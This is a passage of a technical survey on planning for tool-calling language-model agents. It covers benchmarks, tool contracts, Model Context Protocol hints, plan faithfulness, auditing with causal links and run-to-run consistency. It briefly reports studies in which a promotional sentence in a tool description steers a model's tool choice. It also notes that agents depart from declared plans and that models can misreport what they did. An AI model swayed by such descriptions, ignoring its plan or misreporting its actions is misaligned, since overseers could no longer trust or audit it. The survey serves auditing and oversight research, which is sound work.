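Each call's preconditions were in the recorded state, so they were also in the predicted one. If the final recorded state contains the goal, so does the final predicted state. The operators for the successful calls therefore form a valid plan, so a run can't succeed with fewer calls than the shortest plan has actions. For the weather request, this gives a minimum of five calls, but the real number is seven.

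The claim about impossible requests follows because any successful run would correspond to a valid plan. If no valid plan exists, no run can succeed.

These guarantees apply to the operators, not directly to the world, so if a tool returns something useful that its operator doesn't list, CGAP may wrongly conclude that a request is impossible. The planner also stops after examining 2,048 states, and reaching that limit doesn't show whether a plan exists. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 11% of turns ended either in a finding that no plan exists or at this limit. Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how many turns ended each way.

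The propositions also do not cover the steps that depend on the language model's judgment. The model can misread the request, cite the wrong source, accept a wrong result, or misreport what happened in its final reply to the user.

### How CGAP compares with a plain agent

Shrestha and colleagues compared CGAP with a plain agent that calls tools in the usual loop. They used four benchmarks: *ToolSandbox*, with its simulated phone; ComplexFuncBench, which consists of travel requests; BFCL multi-turn, a set of longer conversations; and the retail part of τ²-bench, in which customers change their orders. The *ToolSandbox* scores measure how closely a run matches a set of milestones, and the others are percentages of tasks solved:

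| Model | Method | *ToolSandbox* | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | plain agent | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | CGAP | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | plain agent | 58.6 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | CGAP | 83.1 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | plain agent | 72.4 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | CGAP | 86.3 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

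CGAP scored higher in every comparison, and the improvements were larger than chance would explain. They were generally smallest for GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models.

With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens per task as the plain agent, but the extra computation doesn't explain the result. The plain agent gained only 3.0 to 6.1 points when it spent a similar or greater number of tokens checking its own work. Versions of ReWOO and LLMCompiler, which write a plan before calling tools, also scored well below CGAP.

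CGAP had one advantage on *ToolSandbox*, a set of handwritten rules about how the phone's settings depend on each other. To test how much these mattered, the researchers added the same rules to the plain agent's prompt as sentences. On tasks that depend on the phone's settings, this raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 62.8 to 79.6. CGAP, which uses a program to apply the rules, scored 98.4, so applying them with a program added about as much as putting them in the prompt.

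### What the planner contributes

To isolate the planner's contribution, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the search with a language model and kept the rest of CGAP. The model received the same operators, state and goals, and wrote the plan itself. A program checked the plan and gave the model one chance to correct it. These are the points that search gained over this version:

| Model | *ToolSandbox* | ComplexFuncBench, tasks solved | ComplexFuncBench, correct calls | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
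|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.8 | 3.2 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Search clearly helped the two open models on every measure. For GPT-5 mini, only the gain on *ToolSandbox* was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The weaker models often couldn't produce a valid plan. With gpt-oss-20b, 23% of turns ended because the plan was still invalid after the correction, compared with 4% for GPT-5 mini. Allowing more corrections might have reduced this difference. But gpt-oss-20b also did worse when its plans were valid, partly because those plans changed the phone's settings unnecessarily or in a bad order.

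In another test with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers replaced forward search with a planner that chains backward from the requested results. It collects the tools that supply each missing input and puts them in order, but it ignores delete effects. Compared with the full system, its scores changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|
| *ToolSandbox*, all tasks | −3.1 |
| *ToolSandbox*, tasks that depend on settings | −8.9 |
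| ComplexFuncBench | −0.4 |
| BFCL multi-turn | +0.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | −1.8 |

The only clear loss was on tasks that depend on the phone's settings. For example, if the user wants to text the clinic and leave the phone in low battery mode, nothing makes this planner put `low_power_on` last.

This loss isn't evidence against goal regression, which does account for delete effects. CGAP's success also doesn't show that planning backward is better, because its main planner searches forward. The two planners did about equally well on three of the four benchmarks, where the operators had no delete effects. Both planners keep an explicit record of which calls depend on which. The evidence therefore supports recording dependencies and having a program enforce them, more than it supports either direction of search.

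### If models keep improving

A separate planner will probably contribute less to success as models improve. Its advantage nearly disappeared on most measures with GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro can match classical planners on much harder problems. Shrestha and colleagues didn't test CGAP with a model that strong.

The contracts and checks may remain useful for longer. On *ToolSandbox*, CGAP beat the plain GPT-5 mini agent by 13.9 points but beat a version in which GPT-5 mini wrote the plans by only 4.8, so about nine points of the improvement came from the rest of the system. A developer with a strong model could let it write the plan in any direction and use a program to check each step against the contracts, as *EvoPlan* does for household tasks. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one because the program only has to go through the steps once.

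Classical planners also need less computing power, which is another reason to keep one. Corrêa and colleagues note that these planners typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, while large models need clusters of specialized chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single problem. Classical planners are also still decisively better when the plan has to be as short as possible.

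A planner can also prove that a request is impossible with the tools described to it, whereas a language model may fail to find a plan that exists. If the planner searches every reachable state without finding a plan, the agent can tell the user before making any calls that the request can't succeed without another tool or more information.

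## Where tool descriptions come from and which planning assumptions fail

A planner can prove that a request is impossible only if its list of tools is complete and the contract for each tool is accurate. Someone has to write these contracts and update them as the tools change. Developers can avoid part of this work by storing ready-made plans or relying on what a language model learned in training, but each alternative depends on other assumptions.

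### Operator libraries and plan libraries

An *operator library* contains single actions with their preconditions and effects, such as the table of contracts for the dentist task. A planner combines these actions into plans. A *plan library* contains ready-made plans, and the agent chooses one that suits the situation.

*Hierarchical task networks* formalize hierarchical planning, using a plan library of recipes called *methods*. The planner can check the operators' preconditions as it applies the methods. It considers only the sequences that its methods produce, so it can miss a valid plan that nobody wrote a method for.

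*Belief-desire-intention* agents also use a plan library. Beliefs are the agent's record of the world, desires are the goals it could pursue, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. A stored plan usually has a trigger, a condition for using it and a list of steps. When a user asks to move an appointment, the agent finds a plan triggered by such requests whose condition fits its beliefs, then starts the steps. If a step fails, it can try another plan. In the basic design, the agent doesn't predict what the steps will do, so nobody has to write down their effects.

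An operator library lets a planner handle requests that nobody foresaw, but one wrong contract can break every plan that uses the tool. A developer can test a stored plan as a whole, so it can work even if nobody recorded why each step is there, but it covers only the situations the developer had in mind. If the developer tested a rescheduling plan on phones that always had cellular service, the plan won't include `cellular_on`, and the agent can't work out that it needs this step.

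At a 2026 workshop of the planning conference ICAPS, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, proposed having a classical planner choose large steps, such as booking a flight, and a language-model agent carry out each one. This resembles a hierarchical task network, except that nobody writes methods for the large steps. The agent has to see which flights are available before it can choose one, and listing every carrier and layover in advance would make the planning problem too big.

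### Habits from training

The closest thing a language model has to a plan library is the set of habits it learned in training. A model trained on many calendar programs will usually search for an event before changing it, although no developer gave it a method for this. Such habits can cover situations that the contracts leave out, but they can also vary with the wording of a request. Nobody has listed or checked these habits, so a developer can't look up which ones are missing.

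*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six open models on the same questions in five wordings. One question was how many atoms other than hydrogen a molecule contains. Qwen3-8B called the counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. The fifth wording showed the molecule before the question, and the model counted the atoms in prose instead and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already contained the tool's result, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

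This instability also affected comparisons between models. On the molecule questions, the accuracy gap between two models typically varied by 17 percentage points across wordings when the models decided whether to call a tool, but by only 2 points when the prompt supplied the result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski no longer detected that tools made these comparisons less stable when they used the models' built-in format for tool calls or a second version of the tool description.

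The wording of a tool's description also affects which tool a model calls. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools and added a sentence to one description that called the tool the most effective function for the purpose and recommended calling it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the advertised tool correctly more than seven times as often as the other. A planner with two equivalent tools may take the first one on its list, but the added sentence can't influence its choice, because the sentence is neither a precondition nor an effect.

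### What tool interfaces state

The Model Context Protocol has no field for preconditions or effects, but it does let a server attach four hints about a tool's behaviour. A post about annotations on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives their meanings and defaults:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
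| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true |

These hints can help an application decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but they contain too little information for a planner. Even if a developer marks `low_power_on` as destructive, a planner can't tell from the hint that the tool turns off cellular service.

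Many tools have none of the hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry for *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They found at least one hint on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the collection and set all four hints on every tool. Of the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no hints.

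A server can also set a hint wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. The Model Context Protocol documentation page *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore warns that applications should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. The blog post adds that if a property is useful only when it is true, something stronger than a hint should enforce it. This applies to preconditions and effects, which are useful for planning only when they are true.

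According to a preview on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the July 2026 revision lets an input schema include conditions, such as requiring one argument whenever another is present. These conditions can only cover the arguments, so a schema for `send_text` can't require cellular service.

The same revision makes some dependencies easier to see because servers can no longer rely on a hidden session to connect one call to the next. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), `create_basket` returns a `basket_id`, which `add_item` takes as an argument. A program can find this dependency by comparing the two schemas. But the rule that a basket expires after 24 hours without activity appears only in the written description.

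### The library is complete

A planner assumes that it knows about every action available to it. This assumption can fail for mundane reasons. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies 19 reported issues in which a tool existed on a server but wasn't available to agents in a usable form. In 16 of them, the server had registered the tool incorrectly.

If `cellular_on` were missing from the catalogue, the planner would report that the dentist task is impossible, although the user could turn on cellular service by hand. Regression would show what is missing, because every attempt to send the text leads to a subgoal containing `cellular`, which no available tool adds. The agent could then search a larger catalogue for a tool with that effect, or ask the user to turn on the service.

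### The contracts are true and stay true

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. The comparison program, which uses a language model, found that 9.93% of the tools didn't match their descriptions. Another 11.3% had no description. On 400 tools that people had also checked, the program found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its reports were correct.

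The most common fault was a description of behavior that the code didn't implement. According to one tool's description, the user had to approve each order before it went to an exchange, but the code submitted orders immediately. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. For example, a tool for converting "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service. A contract derived from such a description would contain the same errors.

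An accurate contract can also become outdated. A server can notify applications when its list of tools changes, but the list doesn't change if a developer changes a tool's code and leaves its definition alone. Shi and colleagues recommend that developers update descriptions along with the code, and that registries check that the two match before publishing a tool. An agent can also test predicted effects as it works, for example by reading the appointment back after `update_event`. This would reveal that the appointment hadn't moved, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden upload.

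### Learning contracts from evidence

*Contract2Tool* tests whether a language model can write the contracts. For each of 100 simulated tools, the model receives the name, description, schema and documentation, along with *traces*, records of the state before and after a call. It outputs the tool's preconditions, effects and level of risk. A program then translates these into terms from a fixed list, so that "event identifier" becomes `event_id`, and rejects terms that aren't on the list.

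Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the contracts for the main test. With these contracts, an agent using Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, which shows the model only the next tool on a shortest plan, had a success rate of 0.980, compared with 0.990 with handwritten contracts. Only 77% of Claude's contracts matched the handwritten ones exactly, so many of the differences did no harm.

Traces were most useful for learning effects. From documentation alone, models identified preconditions almost perfectly, but several described a calendar search as producing a list of events. The tool for updating an event needs one event's identifier, so the search's stated effect didn't meet that precondition. With Opus's contracts from documentation, the filter showed the right next tool at 84.1% of steps and no tool at 7.8%. With traces, it showed the right tool every time.

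A real catalogue would be harder because here the researchers supplied the list of terms in advance, and the traces came mainly from correct runs in the same simulated environment as the test tasks. A correct run shows what a tool adds, but not which missing precondition would have made the tool fail. The contracts derived from these traces, like those Babu and Iyer wrote by hand, have no delete effects.

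The dentist task shows how much one error can matter. Suppose every trace of `send_text` began with cellular service already on, so the learned contract omits `cellular`. Or suppose the model reads that `create_event` puts an appointment at a chosen time, and lists `event_moved` among its effects. A planner that looks for the shortest plan would then return these sequences:

| Error | Plan | Result |
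|---|---|---|
| `send_text` lacks the precondition `cellular` | `search_events`, `update_event`, `find_contact`, `send_text` | the text fails |
| `create_event` has the invented effect `event_moved` | `create_event`, `find_contact`, `cellular_on`, `send_text` | every call succeeds, but the old appointment stays |

Both plans are valid according to the contracts. The missing precondition causes an error message, but a model that understood the message would not see `cellular_on` if a filter showed only the next planned tool. The invented effect causes no error, so the assistant records `event_moved` and reports success even though the calendar now has two appointments. The wrong plan is also one call shorter than the right one, so the planner will always choose it.

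### Writing the whole planning problem

A language model can also write the operators, initial state and goal together. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this from an ordinary-language description that names the actions but not their preconditions or effects. The agent writes the problem in PDDL, runs a syntax checker and a planner, and revises its work. It can also have a language model compare the plan with the original description.

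The researchers ran the final plans in simulators for 106 problems, including the Tower of Hanoi and a task in which a robot sorts rings onto pegs. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, 95 plans worked, compared with 79 when the same model wrote the plans directly. These are the results for several versions:

| Version | Plan worked | Plan failed in the simulator | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 95 | 9 | 2 |
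| DeepSeek v4 Flash, without the comparison step | 73 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 31 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 11 | 49 | 46 |

In the third column, the planner found a plan that solved the problem as the model had written it, but not the real problem. For example, models often wrote operators that let the robot take a ring from underneath another. Finding a plan is therefore weak evidence that the operators are right. Comparing the plan with the description caught many of these errors and raised success on the ring problems from 40% to 93%. The agent ran only once on each problem, and every problem had predictable actions and a fully known starting state.

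### Effects are predictable

In the standard model, an action has the same effects every time it runs in a given state. But a real tool call can time out, leaving the agent unsure whether it worked. Trofimov and Novikov consider an agent that gets no response after paying an invoice. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, leave the invoice unpaid if it assumes the payment went through, or refund a payment that never happened.

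Replanning can't settle this unless the agent can find out what happened. The payment service could offer a tool that reports the status of a payment, or it could accept an identifier with each payment and ignore repeats. `idempotentHint` can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but it doesn't supply the identifier.

Tools that contain language models vary even more. Daneshi and colleagues built a travel planner in which Gemma 4 31B makes the bookings. If the model books nothing, the planner tries again. If the model books a different flight from the one in the plan, the planner records the actual booking and replans the rest of the trip. If two bookings clash, the planner removes the later one and replans. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but the researchers didn't measure how often the planner succeeds.

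Removing a booking helps only if the agent can cancel it. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is €1,600 and the flight is non-refundable. A tool that quotes a price without booking would let the agent check the total first. In planning terms, requesting a quote is a sensing action, which lets the agent learn about an effect that would otherwise be uncertain.

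### Only the agent changes the world

If someone deletes the dentist appointment after `search_events` has returned its identifier, the assistant's record still contains `event_id`, so `update_event` appears executable, but the call fails. Checking the state before each step, as PLANEX did for the robot Shakey, catches many such changes. The softbot's method of giving facts expiry dates also helps with those that change over time, such as whether a shopping basket still exists.

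A check can still be out of date by the time the call runs. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, two coding agents start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible updates, so the file's final contents may depend on which update arrives last. The tool could prevent this by rejecting an update if the file has changed since the agent read it, or a separate program could make the agents take turns.

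Other people can also react to an agent's calls before it reverses them. If it withdraws an offer to a supplier, the supplier may already have acted on it. The safest fix is to delay such calls until the rest of the plan has succeeded. In some of the 20 valid orders for the dentist task, the agent texts the clinic before moving the appointment on the calendar. The contracts don't rule out these orders, so a developer would have to make the calendar change a precondition for the text.

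### All tools use the same terms

A planner that matches fields by name, as in Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning, misses connections between tools that use different names for the same thing, so it can fail to find plans that would work. It can also connect fields that share a name but mean different things, which produces plans that don't work. For example, if a calendar and a contact list both return a field called `id`, the planner could pass a contact's identifier to `update_event`.

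A fixed vocabulary solves both problems, but someone has to choose it and decide how detailed it should be. The calendar search in *Contract2Tool* could reasonably produce "a list of events" or "an event identifier", depending on which tool comes next. Daneshi and colleagues suggest that language models could translate between services, whereas older systems relied on handwritten models of each interface. This would make adding services easier, but each translation is another judgment that can be wrong.

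### The goal is a condition the agent can check

Users often leave their goals unclear. "Handle my dentist appointment" could mean finding, moving or cancelling it. Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, address this by having a language model propose several formal goals with a confidence score for each. If the two highest scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the simplest version of their system asks the user when

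$$p_1 < \tau \quad \text{or} \quad p_1 - p_2 < \delta.$$

The developer sets the thresholds $\tau$ and $\delta$, say to 0.7 and 0.2. If the model gives moving the appointment a score of 0.45 and cancelling it 0.40, the system asks the user. Asking is itself an action, with the precondition `ambiguous_goal` and the add effect `goal_specified`.

In tests with 120 tasks and seven models, always pursuing the most likely goal succeeded in 80.1% of runs and achieved a goal the user didn't want in 19.4%. GIST-CMTF succeeded in 97.0% and achieved a wrong goal in 2.5%. However, it asked unnecessary questions in 16.8% of runs where the request was already clear.

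Committing to a formal goal too early can be worse than having none. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 97.5% of tasks when it could see every tool and had no formal goal, 88.3% when a program chose the most likely goal and filtered the tools to match, and 100% with GIST-CMTF. But the possible goals came from a fixed set, and real users may want something that isn't in it.

### Requests with no clear end state

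Some requests stay open-ended even after the user has explained them. Suppose a user asks an agent to "improve this report", and a developer represents the goal as `report_improved` and lists it as an effect of the `edit_report` tool. Regression then produces a plan with one call, so the agent makes a single edit and stops, whether or not the edit helped.

The developer could instead use conditions that a program can check, such as a source for every figure and a limit of ten pages. Regression can work with these and might show, for example, that the agent needs access to a sales database before it can add the missing sources. But the agent could also meet both conditions by deleting every figure without a source, much as the softbot could free disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Adding more conditions prevents particular shortcuts but doesn't define a good report.

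The expected-value rule suits the rest of the task better, because it doesn't need a final state. The agent makes another revision only if the likely improvement is worth the extra work. This requires an estimate of quality, which may come from the model, a separate grader or the user. The agent can still plan backward to find the missing sources, then show the user a draft and let them decide whether to continue.

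## Whether backward planning makes tool sequences predictable and auditable

A person responsible for an agent may want to know, before it starts, which tool calls it could make and, after it finishes, why it made each one. An explicit plan can provide this information, but only if the agent follows the plan and the application keeps a reliable record.

### Two measurable properties

An agent's tool use is *predictable* if an observer can limit in advance which calls may occur and in what order, and if repeated runs of the same task agree. Researchers can measure the first part by counting how many sequences the observer allows and how many runs stay within them. They need both counts because every run would stay within the limits if the observer allowed every sequence. The phone assistant has eight tools, so five calls can form 32,768 sequences. The dentist plan allows only 20 of them, or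 one if the order is fixed.

Tool use is *auditable* if, after the run, an auditor can use the log to match each call to the condition it had to establish and the facts it relied on. A suitable measure is the share of calls the auditor can match to both.

Tool calls can be predictable but hard to audit if a script always makes the same calls without explaining them. If an agent changes its plan often but stores every version, its calls are hard to predict, but a reviewer can still audit them.

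### Causal links

Planners record the purpose of an action as a *causal link*. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, write it as

$$\langle a_p, f, a_c \rangle,$$

where the producer $a_p$ makes the fact $f$ true and the consumer $a_c$ needs it. In the dentist plan, one link is ⟨`find_contact`, `phone_number`, `send_text`⟩. The initial state can also be a producer, and the goal can be a consumer.

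*Partial-order planning* builds a plan from such links and fixes the order of two actions only when it has to. The planner picks a fact the plan still needs, chooses an action that supplies it, and records the link. McAllester and Rosenblatt's *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* gives a sound and complete algorithm of this kind, based on Tate's planner NONLIN.

An action *threatens* a link if it deletes the linked fact and could run between the producer and the consumer. The planner must then move the action before the producer or after the consumer. When the user wants low battery mode on at the end, `low_power_on` threatens the link from `cellular_on` to `send_text`, and the planner can only place it after `send_text`.

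A program can also compute the links for a finished plan. Borrajo and Veloso's algorithm starts with a list of the goal facts and goes through the plan from the last action to the first. When an action supplies a fact that is still needed, the program records a link, removes the fact from the list and adds the action's preconditions. This is goal regression that also records which action needs each fact.

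The links also show when an action has lost its purpose. In Borrajo and Veloso's example, a robot has to pick up two objects in different rooms. If someone hands it the second object, the robot no longer needs to grasp that object, so it doesn't need to prepare the object or go to the second room either. The program removes all three actions.

The purpose of an action can be hard to see without a record of it. *Explainable Planning* (2017) describes an electricity network planner that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the network within its heat limits during the evening peak.

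### An audit of the dentist task

Suppose the assistant's log contains the five planned calls and an unexpected `delete_event`, which requires `event_id`. An auditor could draw up this table:

| Logged call | Facts it relied on, with their source | Fact it established | What needed that fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | `date`, `description` (user's request) | `event_id` | `update_event` |
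| `update_event` | `event_id` (`search_events`), `new_time` (user's request) | `event_moved` | the goal |
| `delete_event` | `event_id` (`search_events`) | `event_deleted` | nothing |
| `find_contact` | `clinic_name` (user's request) | `phone_number` | `send_text` |
| `cellular_on` | `normal_power` (phone's initial state) | `cellular` | `send_text` |
| `send_text` | `phone_number` (`find_contact`), `cellular` (`cellular_on`) | `text_sent` | the goal |

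The deletion stands out only because neither the goal nor any other step depended on its effect. It would pass several other checks, since its precondition held and its identifier came from a real lookup. It also looks related to the request, because people sometimes move an appointment by deleting it and creating a new one.

By then, the appointment is gone. A program that allowed only planned calls would have blocked the deletion before it ran.

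### What the argument assumes

The argument that a plan makes an agent both predictable and auditable has four premises:

1. Every executed call comes from the plan.
2. Each planned call has a recorded purpose.
3. The contracts are true.
4. The log shows what the agent executed.

If all four premises hold, an observer can read the possible calls from the plan, and an auditor can explain every call in the log. A program can satisfy the second premise by computing causal links from the contracts. The other three depend on the agent and its tools.

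### Agents that depart from their plans

A plan in a model's prompt is only advice. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary ReAct loop, with the plan in the prompt. A program matched the agent's actions to the steps of the plan. It counted a run as faithful only if it could match every step it was able to check, in the declared order. These are the percentages of faithful runs:

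| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The WebArena figures are less certain because the paper's text and table give different ranges. The models followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

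This test penalizes skipped steps but allows extra actions between planned ones, so a run with an unplanned `delete_event` could still count as faithful.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan written in prose. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs. The program's agreement with the two judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35. A plan that names specific tool calls would leave less room for disagreement.

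Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by coding agents. Their standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Three separate scores measured how many of these phases the agent carried out, whether it did them in order, and whether it avoided doing anything outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases but often skipped or reordered the planned ones. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and improved success, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

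A program can enforce the plan instead. Oota and colleagues also tested four such programs, one for each type of plan. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, success rose from 0.48 with the plan in the prompt to 0.56 when a program followed a fixed plan, and to 0.92 when a program carried out several candidate plans and kept the best result. The fixed plan is the easiest to predict, but it was the least successful of the four types for this model. Trying several plans works best in a simulator that can be restarted, since texts sent from a real phone under a rejected plan can't be taken back.

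### Checking calls against true contracts

Following a plan is useful only if the plan is valid. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) created 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, whose contracts are true by construction. Each task has a hidden description in PDDL, and the models receive only a prose version. A program checks every action against the hidden description and can identify the first invalid action and the precondition that failed.

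The models either wrote a complete plan or acted one step at a time. GPT-4o did best at writing complete plans, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks when prompted to reason step by step. The best agent acting one step at a time also used GPT-4o, and it solved 40%. Acting one step at a time was no harder in principle, because an agent could retrieve the task description with four calls, write a complete plan and then carry it out.

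Most failures involved an action whose preconditions weren't met. Depending on the prompting method, 46–64% of the written plans for solvable tasks included such an action, so an agent that followed its plan exactly would often have failed too. When the models acted step by step, these actions ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the prompt advised them to do so when unsure. Across both settings, the models recognized an impossible task in only 32 of 360 runs.

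These failure rates probably overstate the problem for current agents. The researchers deliberately chose older models that weren't trained for long reasoning, and one invalid action ended the run, whereas a real tool would often return an error. Each configuration ran only once per task, so the results don't show how much repeated runs vary. The checking method doesn't depend on the model, and a developer could use it to reject invalid calls before they run.

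An ordinary tool's contract may be false. Shi and colleagues caught a PDF converter uploading files. An audit table would show a sensible purpose for the converter and a source for its input, but not the upload.

The log should come from the application that runs the tools, since a model can misreport what it did. Even then, the log can't show whether a call that timed out took effect.

### How much agents vary from run to run

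A common measure of consistency is $\text{pass}^k$, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits it to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. The similarly named pass@k requires only one success in $k$ attempts. If an agent has probability $p$ of succeeding each time and the attempts are independent, then

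$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real attempts often aren't independent.

Two agents can each succeed in half of all attempts even though only one has predictable results. The predictable agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its average $\text{pass}^3$ is 0.5. The other has an even chance of success on every task, so its average is 0.125.

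Recent models' results still vary considerably between runs of the same task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31.2% in all three. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild circuits from experiments on the circuits' pins. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points between two runs, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16.0. Guidance about the circuit's function reduced these differences to 11.0 and 7.1 points, although two other models became less consistent.

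An agent can also succeed every time with different tool calls, so $\text{pass}^k$ doesn't measure whether its calls are predictable. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the calls made by six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, that attempted 19 tasks ten times each. The similarity between two runs was $1 - d/n$, where $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, and $n$ is the length of the longer sequence. Similarity averaged 0.87, where 1 means the sequences are identical. Agreement between the calls' arguments averaged 0.69.

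When runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Vague requests made agents less consistent. On tasks where the similarity between tool sequences was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% on tasks where it was lower.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 models released up to mid-2026. Across five runs of each task, agents tended to use the same types of action but in different orders, even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to solve a task.

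### Does planning reduce the variation?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how backward planning affects run-to-run consistency. The nearest experiments test other kinds of structure.

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran two four-step procedures 100 times under each condition. One procedure calculated expected losses on loans, and the other classified clauses in a contract. In the controlled versions, a program fixed the order of the steps and allowed one tool at each step. The strictest version also required the model to write its plan in a fixed format before it called any tools. These are the shares of runs whose complete record matched the most common one:

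| Task and model | No controls | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contracts, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contracts, Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement in the last column came from a change in how the program recorded the plan, so the experiment doesn't show that planning made the agents' calls much more consistent. In successful runs, the tool sequences were already almost identical without any controls. The records differed mainly because the model worded its plan differently, for example as "load_document" or "Load Document". In the strictest version, the program removed these differences by logging a standard form of the plan instead of the model's wording.

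*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) added formal constraints to robot plans written by language models and ran ten tasks ten times each. The constraints improved the plans and generally made them more repeatable, but plans from small Llama models tended to become less repeatable as they improved. This can happen because a model that fails the same way every time is perfectly repeatable.

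*Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) tested a method for building reusable planning programs. Across five separate attempts to build each program, the method's success rate stayed the same on 14 of 15 tasks, while the rates of several other methods varied widely. This suggests that a careful procedure can produce planners consistently, but the study didn't compare the tool sequences of agents with and without a planner.

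### What can still vary

Even if a program chooses every tool, the model may choose the arguments. Most of the argument differences that Yagubyan found were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters, and they didn't predict failure. A different phone number in `send_text` could be serious, so the audit table should include the values as well as the facts. Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning copies such values from a cited source. The wording of the text message has no source to copy from, so a plan can't predict it the same way.

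Several plans may also be equally short. A planner can always return the same one by breaking ties with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Alternatively, the observer can approve a partial-order plan that permits all 20 orders of the dentist calls. Sometimes the plans use different actions. For example, a bridge can be built from either iron or rope in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024), which computes every partial-order plan for a task. An observer could then see all the options in advance, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

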